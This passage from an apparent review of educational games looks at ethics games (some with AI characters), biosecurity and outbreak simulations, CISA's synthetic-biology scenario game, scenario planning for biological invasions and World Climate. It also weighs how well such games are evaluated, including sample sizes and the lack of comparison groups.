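Before and after the session, the students rated themselves on eight statements about ethical sensitivity. Four concerned awareness of ethical issues, such as knowing that a design can unintentionally disadvantage some groups, and four concerned reasoning about consequences. Scores rose on both sets. The effect sizes (the change relative to how much scores vary) were 1.43 for awareness and 1.28 for reasoning, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

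These numbers probably overstate what the students learned. Someone who has just spent an hour listing the people a contact lens might harm will agree more strongly that designs can harm people. A more convincing test would have been to give them an unfamiliar product and count the problems they found. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group and measured only immediate effects, so the study can't show whether the AI characters helped. The students themselves gave much of the credit to listing stakeholders and writing reviews, which Judgment Call players already did without AI characters.

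The students also rated one another and the AI characters out of four. Seo and colleagues found that human peers scored higher on every measure.

| Measure | Human peers | AI characters |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the discussion | 3.31 | 2.91 to 3.03 |
| Creative or unexpected ideas | 3.06 | 2.28 to 2.39 |
| Influence on the rater | 3.18 | 2.71 to 2.78 |

Students mainly complained that the characters agreed with almost everything. They wanted rebuttals and an explanation of how a character had reached its view. They were also less forgiving of AI mistakes than of human ones. When Song suggested putting an LED in the contact lens, one student trusted the AI less, but later said the same idea would have been understandable from a human studying welfare. Song still had some effect on another student, who kept looking for solutions and wondering whether Song would be satisfied with them.

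Even so, the students preferred to question the AI. Each could address three AI characters and two people, so about 60 per cent of their questions would have gone to the AI if they had chosen at random. The actual figure was 80 per cent, or 59 of 74 questions. The students said that questioning a person risked seeming confrontational. This is a drawback in a lesson on ethics, because Widder's participants found it very difficult to challenge colleagues at work, and these students mostly practised on software instead.

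### An AI start-up with dice

*Simulating Interdisciplinary Ethics in the Engineering Business through an AI Startup Game* (Goetze, 2026) describes a game in which students run an imaginary AI company. Twenty students played it during part of a workshop at Cornell University in September 2025. Goetze designed the game out of dissatisfaction with ordinary case studies, comparing them to dissecting a frog, where students learn something but the frog doesn't react. Half the students came from engineering or computing, and Goetze mixed them with students from fields such as law and business in groups of four or five, each including a facilitator.

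JinnAI, the company in the game, makes chatbots and hopes to sell shares to the public soon. Its new chief AI officer annoys his secretary by letting a bot write his emails. In the first stage, each group chooses between a tutor for students and a guide to regulations for small businesses. Members are told to favour ethical reasons over economic ones. They give reasons for and against, agree on a choice, and then someone rolls two dice.

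A total of 6 or less brings a bad outcome and a total of 7 to 9 brings a good one, each 42 per cent of the time. A total of 10 or more, which happens 17 per cent of the time, brings a good outcome and a token that adds 2 to the next roll. The token cuts the chance of a bad outcome on that roll to 17 per cent.

The group reads a card for its choice and result. If the regulation guide goes badly, some businesses complain that it misled them into costly fines, and the card includes a question about how much responsibility the designers bear. In the second stage, the group picks the underlying AI model, choosing between a large one that is easy to adapt but more likely to make things up and one that uses less energy but takes more work. In the third stage, two groups of protesters appear, and what happened earlier determines which ones. If a tutoring bot went wrong and runs on the large model,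 for example, the protesters are angry parents and environmentalists. The players decide how to respond, or whether to respond at all.

The dice rolls don't depend on how well a group argued, so a careful decision can end badly and a careless one can end well. This happens in real companies too, but a student could also conclude that ethics is mostly luck. The cards for good outcomes counter this by including awkward questions too. A group that succeeds with the efficient model learns that extracting materials used in the servers it bought produces toxic waste, and has to consider how sustainable its product is.

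Goetze admits that the game is closer to a script than to open role-play. For example, in the first stage a group can choose which chatbot to build but can't refuse to build either. The workshop ended with a debrief, but Goetze hasn't yet studied whether students learned more than they would have from an ordinary case. Controlled trials of other learning games exist, but they can't show whether this one teaches more than a case does.

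### Winning arguments and imagining locusts

*Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a course whose students made a game called Debatable. Players argue for positions they may not hold, then vote for the most convincing argument. A game that rewards persuasion might teach students little more than how to win arguments. Nissim and colleagues reply that rhetoric suits a subject with few definite truths, where people have much to gain from hearing several views.

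There is good reason to hear several views, but the most popular argument may not be the best one. One of Widder's participants noticed that he talked so much that others agreed with him too quickly. In a vote, this would give his argument an advantage. Assigned positions can help a junior player, who can attack a senior colleague's view and explain that her card required it.

Some designers avoid competition. Players of The Desk must decide together, and in the University of Greenwich's *ethixCube*, a game for teaching ethics more generally, the aim is "not to win but to reason together". But Seo's students were frustrated by partners who never argued back. It seems better for players to argue without competing to win.

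Players may also spend their time on harms that are merely odd. Ethica ex Machina, another game from the same course, rewards the funniest combination of cards, and one of the answers is "Will Smith eating spaghetti". The students who made it included a glossary and a notice that it is only a playful introduction. In Quartet, a third game, players collect sets of cards on themes such as privacy and bias, and could win without discussing ethics. Nissim and colleagues don't measure what players learn from any of the three games.

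Martelaro and Ju, quoted by Widder and colleagues, defend some lightheartedness because it makes conversations about negative subjects more productive. Ballard and her co-designers say that fiction lets a team discuss harm without accusing anyone present. The interviews support both claims about conversation, but Widder and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such talk prevents harm.

Players are also bad at judging which harms are odd. "Random crashes" might seem like a joke card until a man at the table remembers a death. Even so, players of What Could Go Wrong? don't have to say how likely a harm is, how bad it would be or who should prevent it, so a class could spend as long on the locusts as on the blind pedestrian. In Judgment Call, players have to choose the most pressing problems and look for remedies, but a teacher using What Could Go Wrong?, the simpler game, would have to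 raise those questions in the debrief.

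## How do games and scenarios teach biosecurity and its possible futures?

Most biosecurity games, unlike *What Could Go Wrong?*, require players to choose a protective measure and defend it. The danger might be a laboratory accident, a natural outbreak, a biologist who means harm or a foreign pest, all of which count as biosecurity here.

### Dinosaurs in the laboratory

Cards for Biosafety is mainly about accidents. Delft University of Technology and the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies the effects of technology, made it for young biotechnologists (master's students, doctoral students and postdocs). Like What Could Go Wrong?, the game draws on Cards Against Humanity, but it adds a second set of cards for solutions.

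*About Dinosaurs in Laboratories* (Freese and Bekebrede, 2023) describes a card game for three to eight people, with rounds of about ten minutes. The facilitator begins with a scenario, such as basic research on mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. Each player gets five risk cards, picks one and argues that it suits the scenario, and the group votes for a winner. Each player then gets five measure cards and argues that one of them is the best way to deal with the winning risk, and the group votes again.

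Suppose "non-labelled containers on workbench" wins the first vote. A player who holds the measure "make instructions in several languages" could argue that a new colleague left the bottles blank because she couldn't read the rules. The designers removed phrases such as "due to" from the cards so that players would have to supply the whole explanation themselves.

Some cards are jokes. For example, a player may have to argue that the main risk is a dinosaur in the laboratory, and in the debrief a senior researcher can connect the dinosaur to visitors who wander into a restricted area. Rathenau Instituut's *Cards for Biosafety* (2022) recommends mixing young and experienced players, with a senior researcher or biosafety officer as moderator. Mixed groups can vote in secret so that junior players don't copy senior ones.

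The designers have evaluated the game twice. *Risk Management Can Actually Be Fun* (Freese, Tiemersma and Verbraeck, 2022) reports on two online workshops with 12 participants and concludes that the game achieved its learning goal. Workshops this small are good for finding confusing rules but can't show how much a typical player learns.

For the later evaluation, the developers sent the game to people around the world who had expressed interest in it. In March and April 2022 they emailed these contacts a questionnaire to forward to their players, and 17 people completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the game 4.41 for fun and 1.29 for boredom. Fourteen said they had gained new insights. Freese and Bekebrede also gave them verbs such as "recognise", "explain" and "defend" from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of learning from remembering facts to creating something new. They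 asked respondents what the game had enabled them to do. Respondents answered for every level, and one said the game had helped them understand "how things can go wrong".

None of this tested what the players knew. People can say that a game helped them evaluate risks without being any better at it, and Freese and Bekebrede acknowledge that people can overestimate or underestimate their own learning. Nine of the 17 had played more than a month before the questionnaire. Only four were master's or doctoral students and none was a postdoc, so the questionnaire reached few of the people the game was for. Ten agreed that the game provided new knowledge, one was neutral and two disagreed. Freese and Bekebrede calculate the percentages out of 17 without explaining the four missing answers.

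### Bricks that grow

Goetze, who designed the AI start-up game, had earlier written a game for a graduate engineering seminar at Cornell in autumn 2023. The subject was engineered living materials, which contain living organisms. The students had read about a brick made of plant fibre, fungus and bacteria. Engineers can program the bacteria to change colour when water is contaminated, for example, but the organisms might escape.

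*Roleplaying Game–Based Engineering Ethics Education*, by Goetze, describes a game in which groups of four or five play engineering firms that the United Nations has hired after an earthquake. Each firm uses its bricks to build shelters, and the one with the highest "community health" score wins. Before building, each firm divides five points among the material's strength, its programmed features and its biocontainment, which covers both stopping the organisms from escaping and protecting them from infection.

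In every round, the group rolls one die for each point it has in biocontainment and counts only the highest. A group with no points rolls two dice and counts the lower. On a 5 or 6, everything stays safe. On a 3 or 4, the organisms spread into the surroundings and the group loses 3 community health. On a 1 or 2, the material becomes infected, and the group loses 5 community health and a point from one of the material's three attributes. These rules give the following odds.

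| Points in biocontainment | Safe | Organisms spread | Material infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 4 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

Students can see from this that the first two points reduce the risk most and that even spending the maximum leaves some risk. They also can't use the points they spend on containment for stronger shelters.

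The groups also make three ethical choices, and the instructor reveals the consequences only after they have decided. A wealthy business owner offers the firm money to divert bricks to a remote region where his relatives live. Later, when citizens start to worry about the material, the firm can educate the public or lobby politicians. At the end, it can stay to help with the clean-up or leave.

The scoring makes these choices easier than they sound. A group that stays gets 8 points of community health, while one that leaves gets the result of a containment roll, at most 6. Refusing the business owner is worth 12 points more than accepting. Accepting gives a group five points to improve its material, but for Goetze's example of a balanced material, these would add only about eight points of community health on average over the remaining rounds. Students could reasonably conclude that doing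 right by the community also wins, though a real firm often has to give something up to do it. A teacher could make leaving worth more than staying and see whether anyone still stays.

Goetze wants students to be able to describe ethical problems with these materials and justify their decisions, so a 15-minute debrief follows the half-hour game. The only evidence that it worked is an informal report from the engineering instructor that students were still mentioning the game in later classes, which suggests it was memorable.

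### An outbreak that spreads by phone

Operation Outbreak began in 2015 with Todd Brown, a civics teacher at Sarasota Military Academy in Florida, whose pupils were interested in the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He contacted Pardis Sabeti, who studies infectious disease at Harvard, and ran a simulation without computers. Popular Science's *This outbreak simulator predicted the strange twists in our pandemic behavior* reports that Brown, Sabeti and her colleague Andrés Colubri introduced a phone app in late 2017. When two players come close, the app can pass a virtual pathogen between their phones by Bluetooth. Players can scan QR codes to get masks, tests or vaccinations, as the University of Queensland's *AI4Pandemics Talk #22* describes.

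Students play doctors, epidemiologists, government officials, soldiers, journalists or members of the public. Your Observer's *Sarasota Military Academy students survive pandemic simulation* describes one school's simulation, in which the officials had $300 million to divide among health organisations and had to keep enough back for a vaccine. The epidemiologists had to identify the disease, which turned out to be severe acute respiratory syndrome. Of the 196 students, 38 "died".

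A run at Georgetown University on 27 March 2026 used a virus resembling measles and gave the players household incomes. Nochimson's *Research ‘Breaks Out’* describes participants hurrying through the corridors to complete tasks for stamps, which they exchanged at a bank for the poker chips they needed to buy food. Omer Sharon, a law student, played a member of a poor household that trusted the government. He had to keep working when his partner fell ill, though the family later followed official advice and took the vaccine. A player in that position can see why some families find it harder than others to follow advice to stay at home.

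*Preventing Outbreaks through Interactive, Experiential Real-Life Simulations* (Colubri, Kemball and colleagues, 2020) describes an app-based simulation meant to teach students how pathogens spread and what difference countermeasures make. The app records data that the class can examine afterwards. In a college lesson on MERLOT, a library of teaching materials, students watch a replay of their own outbreak and answer worksheet questions about it. An epidemiology worksheet is meant for introductory and nursing students, and a virology one for senior students in their clinical year.

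More advanced students can investigate a simulated outbreak among other people. At Murdoch University in Australia, students worked with live data from participants without knowing what the pathogen was. *Innovative outbreak simulation brings real world epidemiology to life for MIDSC students* names Colubri as the simulation's developer. The students interpreted reports of mosquitoes and sick animals, chose diagnostic tests and wrote press releases under time pressure. They had to decide what to tell the public before they were sure, which is hard to practise with a worksheet.

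The evidence that Operation Outbreak teaches these things is thin. The Broad Institute, the research centre where Sabeti's group helped develop the game, says it has trained 6,000 students in 50 schools, but this measures its reach rather than how much students learned. At Georgetown, participants said they had fun and learned a lot, and the organisers planned to spend months studying the data. In Utah, people who tried the game at a June 2025 session were to contribute to a study of how it affects students' engagement and understanding, according to Health Science Summer Conference's *Simulating Science* (2025).

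*Analyzing the impact of a real-life outbreak simulator on pandemic mitigation*, a modelling study by Specht, Sani and colleagues, examines whether the app can help researchers understand how diseases spread. It might do so even if the students learned nothing. The app's measurements are also limited because Bluetooth detects nearby phones, not shared air. Two people on either side of a thin wall might infect each other in the game, and someone who leaves her phone in a bag across the room might escape infection.

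In December 2019, weeks before the first reported American case of COVID-19, pupils in Sarasota played the game with a simulated new respiratory virus. Broad Institute's *Training Teens for the Next Pandemic* reports that some of them hoarded food and face masks. The resemblance to the pandemic is a striking coincidence, but it doesn't show that those pupils behaved any more sensibly in the real one a few months later.

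### Three hours with CISA's controller

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Alternative Futures* (2023), a game about synthetic biology, for adults who run or protect essential services. Synthetic biology means redesigning organisms to give them new abilities or make products. The game is written as a script for the facilitator, whom CISA calls the controller. Players take part as themselves, draw on what they know from work, and decide what to do now about dangers that could plausibly arise in the next 10 to 15 years.

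The game needs at least three people, usually on a video call. The introduction takes 18 minutes, including a practice round about reducing car accidents and a short account of the state of synthetic biology. The controller assigns three roles, which rotate after each round. The Innovator proposes initiatives, the Devil's Advocate attacks them, and the Judge decides how likely they are to succeed. Extra players join the Innovator.

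The player who logged on first chooses a social, technological, economic, environmental or political disruption. Suppose she chooses the political one. The controller reads out a story set in 2028, in which a company discovers that one of its biologists has been stealing samples. The police find a laboratory in his home, where he has made smallpox DNA. Nobody has been hurt, but politicians want to restrict sales of laboratory supplies, and many researchers object that this would delay work on cancer and other diseases. The question for the round is what should be done about the misuse of synthetic biology. The rest of the round described here follows CISA's procedure, but the arguments are invented.

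1. **Proposal, 15 minutes.** The Innovator can make up to three proposals, with up to three arguments for each. She suggests a law that would require DNA suppliers to check their customers. The controller asks whether anything similar has worked before and whose support she would need.
2. **Attack, 10 minutes.** The Devil's Advocate replies that foreign suppliers would ignore the law and that small laboratories would have to wait weeks for harmless orders.
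3. **Rebuttal, 5 minutes.** The Innovator answers that public funders could refuse to pay for DNA from suppliers that don't check.
4. **Judgement, 5 minutes.** The Judge gives each proposal a high, medium or low chance of success, explains why, and rolls a 20-sided die for each. A high-rated proposal succeeds on 6 or more, a medium one on 11 or more, and a low one on 16 or more. These are chances of 75, 50 and 25 per cent.

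The group can then talk for up to ten minutes about how to strengthen the proposals. The winner of the round chooses the next kind of disruption. After three rounds, the controller moves a marker that shows how resilient the country's infrastructure has become. For each round, the marker rises two places if all three proposals succeeded and one place if two did. Otherwise it falls one place.

The marker is a poor guide to how good the proposals were, because its movement also depends on dice, which stand for everything the game leaves out. It still falls 16 per cent of the time when the Judge rates all three proposals high, and half the time when all three are medium. CISA expects this to frustrate people, so the controller acknowledges it at the end and tells the players that their ideas matter more than the result.

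A proposal also counts as a success only if people could carry it out and it would substantially improve security. The Judge can therefore give a useless law that is easy to pass the same low rating as an excellent one that Congress would never pass. A controller can help players learn from the rating by asking the Judge which problem she had in mind.

Only two of the five scenarios are mainly about harmful organisms. The others are about violent protests over laboratory-grown meat, hackers who steal biotechnology companies' secrets, and cheap synthetic starch from an invented country. Even in the bird flu scenario, where farmers cull about 130 million chickens, players must work out how to produce laboratory-grown meat faster. This suits an agency concerned with supply chains, but a group could finish the game without discussing how to stop an outbreak. A biosecurity teacher should probably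 choose the scenarios rather than let the players choose.

In the final 20 minutes, CISA has the players discuss what they learned, what surprised them and what their organisations would do differently. The last question is probably the most useful in the guide, because players might take their answers back to work. The guide includes no test of what players have learned.

### How to build several futures

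CISA's Judge assesses each proposal against one imagined future, whereas scenario planners compare decisions across several. In *Trouble on the horizon*, Hulme (2024) reviews how researchers do this for biological invasions, in which plants, animals or microbes establish themselves and spread after people move them to new places.

Horizon scanning can provide the raw material for these exercises. It looks for poorly known issues that may become important in the next 10 to 20 years. A team of 10 to 20 experts looks for early signs, and each expert writes one or more short "scans" that explain what is new, how large it could become and when. The target is about 20 scans in total. The experts review and rank one another's scans anonymously, discuss them, merge similar ones and rank them again to produce a shortlist.

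Many researchers use the term in a simpler sense, to mean listing the known pests most likely to arrive soon. Hulme calls this environmental scanning. It can work very well. A British list ranked the quagga mussel first, and somebody found one in the UK five months after the list was published. But more than half the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing themselves outside their home region, so a list of known invaders would have missed them.

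Horizon scans can also miss major developments. One team anticipated that genetic tools for controlling pests and changes in trade agreements would matter, but it did not foresee a global pandemic or the rise of AI. Hulme suggests asking every participant for at least one "wild card", a very unlikely event with large effects. He also wants more varied teams, because experts tend to notice changes in their own fields.

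The usual way to turn such material into scenarios is the two-by-two matrix. Planners choose two forces that are important, very uncertain and independent of each other. They describe two opposite outcomes for each force, then write a story for each of the four combinations. South African researchers combined a strong or weak economy with strong or weak regulation to imagine how invasive trees and shrubs might spread. Only one of their four stories, Garden of Eden, included effective control.

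In one invented example, an island whose economy depends on apples wants to keep out foreign pests. Its planners don't know whether people will buy many more plants online from abroad, or whether growers who find pests will report them or hide them for fear of losing their orchards.

| | Growers report pests | Growers hide pests |
|---|---|---|
| **Online plant imports soar** | *Busy summer.* Pests arrive every month, but officials usually reach them while they are in one orchard. | *Silent spread.* Pests arrive every month and cross the island before officials hear of them. |
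| **Online plant imports collapse** | *Quiet harbour.* Few pests arrive, and inspectors have little to do. | *One bad secret.* Few pests arrive, but a single hidden outbreak could ruin the harvest. |

The planners can now compare ways to spend their money. Parcel scanners would be worth buying if imports soar, but would sit unused if imports collapse. A team that destroys infested trees is useful only if growers call it in time. Compensating growers who report pests would help most in the two futures where growers would otherwise hide them, and would cost little when few pests arrive. It would waste the most money in Busy summer, where growers would have reported pests anyway. If the island can afford that waste, compensation is the safest of the three choices, and the planners can conclude this without deciding which future is most likely.

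Another method starts with four standard types of future, or archetypes. In Continued Growth, today's trends continue. In Collapse, society breaks down. In a Disciplined Society, people accept limits for the sake of shared values, often to avoid collapse. In a Transformative future, politics, technology and much else change in new ways. Researchers used these types to imagine South Africa 50 years from now and beyond. They called the growth future New Pangea, after the ancient supercontinent, and worked backwards to see what might lead to each future and how to avoid the worst. The archetypes make planners consider extremes that they might not reach by starting from two chosen forces. But the endings are fairly predictable, and Hulme calls the fate of invasive species in these stories "self-evident".

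Hulme mainly criticises researchers on biological invasions for relying too heavily on these two methods. He suggests they do so because most are environmental scientists, who tend to prefer structured, repeatable procedures. The methods strongly influence the stories. One global project produced 16 storylines from six forces, then kept four that closely match the usual worst, expected, best and transformed futures. Most of the forces the team had started with dropped out, including some it had judged important and highly uncertain. According to Hulme, all the published stories about invasions fall roughly on a line from economic growth to environmental protection. When projects agree, it may therefore be because they used similar methods.

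The criticism is plausible, though Hulme draws on only a handful of projects, and one South African group did use different methods. The stories might also be similar because trade and environmental policy actually matter most. Somebody could test this by giving comparable groups the same question but different methods.

One alternative Hulme recommends is backcasting, in which people describe a future they want and work backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. Another is incasting, in which small groups read ready-made stories and work out the consequences for their own subject. Incasting would be easy to do in a classroom, and CISA's players already do something similar, one story at a time. To bring the exercise closer to scenario planning, a controller could ask at the end which of the day's proposals would still help in the other two futures. Hulme also lists role-playing among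 the methods that nobody has yet explored for reducing the risks of invasions, although researchers have run experimental games about farm disease.

### Teaching about misuse without a recipe

Anyone who teaches about deliberate misuse has to avoid giving students instructions for it. Designers mostly manage this by having players decide what institutions should do. In CISA's smallpox story, the police find the laboratory before the players decide anything, so nobody needs to know how the biologist made the DNA. The players argue about who should be able to buy supplies and how oversight would burden honest researchers.

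*Biosecurity & Bioethics Education Resource* (Olsen and Lee, 2025) takes the same approach in its lesson plans for high schools and universities, which use case studies with invented names, places and situations. In one, a researcher named Ariana trains an AI model on influenza data to help choose the strains for the annual vaccine. The model also predicts which uncommon strains could be unusually harmful, and she worries that somebody could use it to design a worse virus. Students read for ten minutes, then spend about half an hour on questions such as whether the work is dual-use (useful for both good and harm) and what researchers and journals should do about publishing it. They can discuss these questions without seeing the data or learning how to alter a virus.

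Games can also replace technical detail with numbers and cards. In Goetze's game, "biocontainment 3" stands for all the engineering that keeps the organisms in place. In Operation Outbreak, the pathogen exists only in software, so a teacher can make it more contagious without telling anyone how to do that to a real virus. The players' main jobs are to respond to the pathogen or survive it.

If an exercise leaves out technical detail, participants who don't know how DNA suppliers check orders may propose rules that can't work. A page on who does the checking, how long it takes and what it costs would solve most of this problem without describing a dangerous sequence. Working biologists need more detail because they have to recognise hazards in their own experiments.

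Exercises that draw on students' own work are harder to teach safely. Cards for Biosafety includes blank cards so that players can add their own projects, and Olsen and Lee suggest that graduate students assess the security risks of their own research in a short essay or a talk to classmates. Because that assignment involves real details, a teacher should read the essays before anyone gives a talk. A student who has found a serious weakness may not realise that it shouldn't be described to the class.

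## Do players learn, and does the learning last?

The best evidence comes from World Climate, a simulation of United Nations climate talks. Its players knew somewhat more about the climate straight after a session, but the researchers didn't check whether the gain lasted for months. There is much less evidence for games about advanced AI, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation of Intelligence Rising's players.

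Designers of ethics and biosecurity games have mostly asked players how much they learned. Sens, Ng and colleagues (2019) warn that such answers may exaggerate the benefit because games are fun. Their draft paper about a University of British Columbia course, *Using a Table Top Role-Playing Game Assignment to Enhance Student Learning*, also relies on a student survey, and they apply the warning to their own results.

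### Five ways a game can "work"

When organisers say a game worked, they could mean that players enjoyed it, gained knowledge, learned a new skill, became more worried about a risk, or acted differently afterwards. Any of these can happen without the others.

| Outcome | A reasonable way to measure it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Ask players anonymously | Reporting enjoyment as learning |
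| Knowledge | Set questions with right answers before and after play | Asking players whether they learned |
| Skill | Set a new task, and have it marked by somebody who doesn't know who played | Asking players whether they feel more capable |
| Concern | Ask how worried players are, or how likely they think a disaster is | Treating more worry as better understanding |
| Later action | Check months later what players did | Asking what they intend to do |

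Skill is probably the hardest to measure, because learners have to produce work that a marker can judge. In the British Columbia course, students design a role-playing game set on Earth a century from now. Each student writes one report on the future climate of a particular place and another on its genetic technology and society. Teams then turn these reports into an adventure with characters and play it in the last class. The instructors mark both reports and the adventure, so they can see whether a student can build a future from published research. To show that the assignment improved this ability, they would also need similar work from before the course, or from students who had written ordinary essays.

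Sens and colleagues think students learn more from creating a game than from playing one. This is plausible, since their students spend about 12 hours of class time on the design and only three playing the result. But it means that success with the assignment would be weak evidence that people learn from playing a game for an afternoon.

### What the climate negotiators learned

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) studied 39 sessions of World Climate in eight countries, with 2,042 participants aged from 11 to over 75. Sessions lasted from 90 minutes to three hours.

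Participants formed six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation got a two-page briefing. The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, gave a short talk on climate change. The delegations then negotiated over their future emissions, their forests, and how much money to give to or request from a climate fund, aiming to keep warming well below 2°C by 2100.

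After the first round, the facilitator entered the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model that calculates their effect on the climate in about a second. In the designers' experience, the first pledges always fall short and often lead to about 3.3°C of warming. Participants were often surprised and wanted to know why. The facilitator explained, the participants negotiated again, and the session ended with a debrief.

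Many participants expected carbon dioxide in the air to fall once emissions fell, and were surprised that it kept rising. The designers compare the atmosphere to a bathtub. Suppose 10 units of carbon dioxide flow in each year and oceans and plants remove 5. If countries cut emissions to 8, the level still rises by 3 units a year. It stops rising only when emissions fall to 5, the rate of removal. Actual emissions are also roughly twice the rate of removal.

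Participants completed one survey before the session and another after it, with a gap of a few minutes to several days each time. Some questions had right answers, and others were about feelings and intentions.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that people are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understood how carbon dioxide builds up | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
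| Recognised its harmful effects (scale from 0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Felt urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Felt hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intended to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

For the build-up question, the average change was 0.17 and the typical spread of people's scores was about 0.49, which gives an effect size of 0.35. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium, so all six changes were small. They were very unlikely to be due to chance, because the sample was so large.

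The result on the build-up question is the most impressive, because people with scientific training often get that question wrong and caring more about the climate isn't enough to answer it. Still, half the respondents got it wrong after facilitators had specifically explained the point during the session.

Rooney-Varga and colleagues report much larger effects among people who started low. For example, urgency rose by 0.86 of the spread in the third of respondents who felt the least urgency at the start. The game probably didn't cause all of this. On any imperfect questionnaire, some of the people with the lowest scores will have scored lower than they usually would, and they will score higher next time whatever happens in between. The highest scorers will tend to drop for the same reason, and in this study they did, slightly, on all four measures that the researchers split this way. This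 can't explain the rise across the whole sample, but it makes the 0.86 a poor estimate of what the game does for people who start low.

The results also cover only the 42 per cent of participants who completed enough of both questionnaires. These people started with stronger intentions to act, and knew more about the effects of climate change, than those who filled in only the first questionnaire. The researchers got similar results when they left out the sessions with the fewest usable answers. The 44 per cent of participants who had to take part for a course unrelated to the climate gained about as much as the volunteers.

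Americans who opposed government regulation of markets learned at least as much as other players. Before the session, 65 per cent of them knew that people are the main cause of climate change, compared with 86 per cent of those who favoured regulation. Afterwards, the figures were 82 and 91 per cent. The study reports that the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this does not show that the gap had closed. The researchers used a strict threshold to limit false discoveries across 104 tests, and a gap of nine points would have been significant at the ordinary one. The study's effect sizes for these players are also inconsistent. Their gain in urgency is 0.62 in the text and 0.50 in a table, though both are larger than the gain in the full sample.

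### Would a lecture have done as well?

The World Climate study had no comparison group. Participants heard a talk with slides, used a computer model, negotiated and debriefed, and any of these could have produced the gains. They might also have paid more attention to certain facts because the first survey had asked about them. Rooney-Varga and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary lectures on climate change have little effect, but they acknowledge that they didn't test a lecture and suggest doing so in future work.

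A fair comparison would give a second group of similar people the same slides, model and amount of time, but no roles. Anything the players learned beyond what this group learned would be due to the role-play. If the second group got no lesson, the comparison would only show that people learn more about a subject by spending three hours on it than by spending none.

The same question matters when reading a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. An average effect for "games" can combine trials that compared games with a good lecture and trials that compared them with no teaching, which measure different things. The skill being taught also matters. Researchers had pooled studies of flight simulators by 1992, but an examiner can watch a trainee pilot land a real aircraft, while nobody can test the players of an AI game in a real crisis.

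Studies of classroom role-play have relied heavily on attitude surveys, which critics quoted by Sens and colleagues consider too weak to support the claims made for role-play. Sens and colleagues also mention a 2011 comparison in which active teaching methods produced better understanding than lectures. This is encouraging, but active methods include much more than role-play, such as ordinary class exercises that take ten minutes to set up.

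### How many players a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI game teaches more than a lecture. She randomly assigns people to one or the other, gives everyone the same test, and hopes to detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary). If the standard deviation is 10 marks, the difference is 5 marks, and the average player would score higher than about 69 per cent of the lecture group.

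She also decides to accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. For a difference of *d* standard deviations, the number of people she needs in each group is approximately:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With *d* at 0.5, the formula gives 63 people in each group, and a small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises this to 64. Detecting smaller differences takes far more people.

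| Difference in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.35 | 130 |
| 0.2 | 394 |
| 0.1 | 1,571 |

World Climate's players scored 0.35 higher on the build-up question than they had before the game. If a lecture had raised scores by 0.25, the game's advantage would be only 0.1, and a researcher would need more than 3,000 people to detect it reliably.

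These figures assume that everyone learns independently, but people in the same game share a facilitator and a story. If ten people play together and a tenth of the variation in scores comes from which session they attended, the researcher needs 1.9 times as many people. That means about 122 players in thirteen sessions, and another 122 people for the lecture if she also teaches it in groups of ten. According to Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), roughly 150 people played Intelligence Rising in the 18 months to April 2024, so a proper trial would have needed most of them to take part and finish the test.

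Most of the ethics and biosecurity games have been evaluated with a few dozen people or fewer. A study that small could miss a useful effect, and any large effect it reports may be due to chance, which produces large effects more often in small studies than in big ones.

### Months later, and after the debrief

World Climate's second survey came too early to show whether the learning lasted. Sens and colleagues surveyed students, but the survey can't establish their claim, a common one, that students remember material longer from role-playing games than from lectures. A researcher would need to retest students taught each way some months later, preferably with new questions so that they can't just remember the old answers.

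The comparison group is even more important in a delayed test, particularly for AI. Someone who plays an AI game in March will have read a lot of news about AI by September, and may know more than she did right after playing. Unless similar people who didn't play take the same test, nobody can tell whether the game contributed to the gain. Drop-outs are also a problem, because the players who respond six months later are probably the ones who liked the game.

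Rooney-Varga and colleagues measured what World Climate players intended to do, such as talk to friends or take political action, and say that whether people follow through still needs to be checked. They also report that 95 per cent of respondents said their motivation "increased a lot", "increased a little" or "stayed high". Since 14 per cent chose "stayed high", 81 per cent felt more motivated.

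The study can't show how much the debrief helped, because every session ended with one. An organiser could measure this with little extra work by having everyone play the same game, then testing a random half of the players just before the debrief and the rest just after it. If the debrief teaches anything, the players tested after it should score higher. Players should also rate how sure they are of their answers, because an important purpose of a debrief is to make people less confident about lessons that came from one unusual run.

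### Has anybody evaluated Intelligence Rising's players?

CSER says that the designers survey players before and after the game, and promises a series of publications "shortly". By June 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, had not formally published what it had learned from evaluations going back to 2019. It was preparing a paper on the game's effect on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, and planned to bring in outside evaluation experts. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues again promised a study based on surveys and interviews, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by October 2026.

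So far they have published only the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after games. The facilitators reported large changes in what players believed. Players became more willing to accept that AI could transform society, and more aware of how much depends on cybersecurity and computing power. They also noticed how easily other people's plans could wreck their own. These are sensible things to learn, but the people reporting them designed and ran the game. Players who have just enjoyed a four-hour game are also unlikely to tell the facilitator that they learned nothing.

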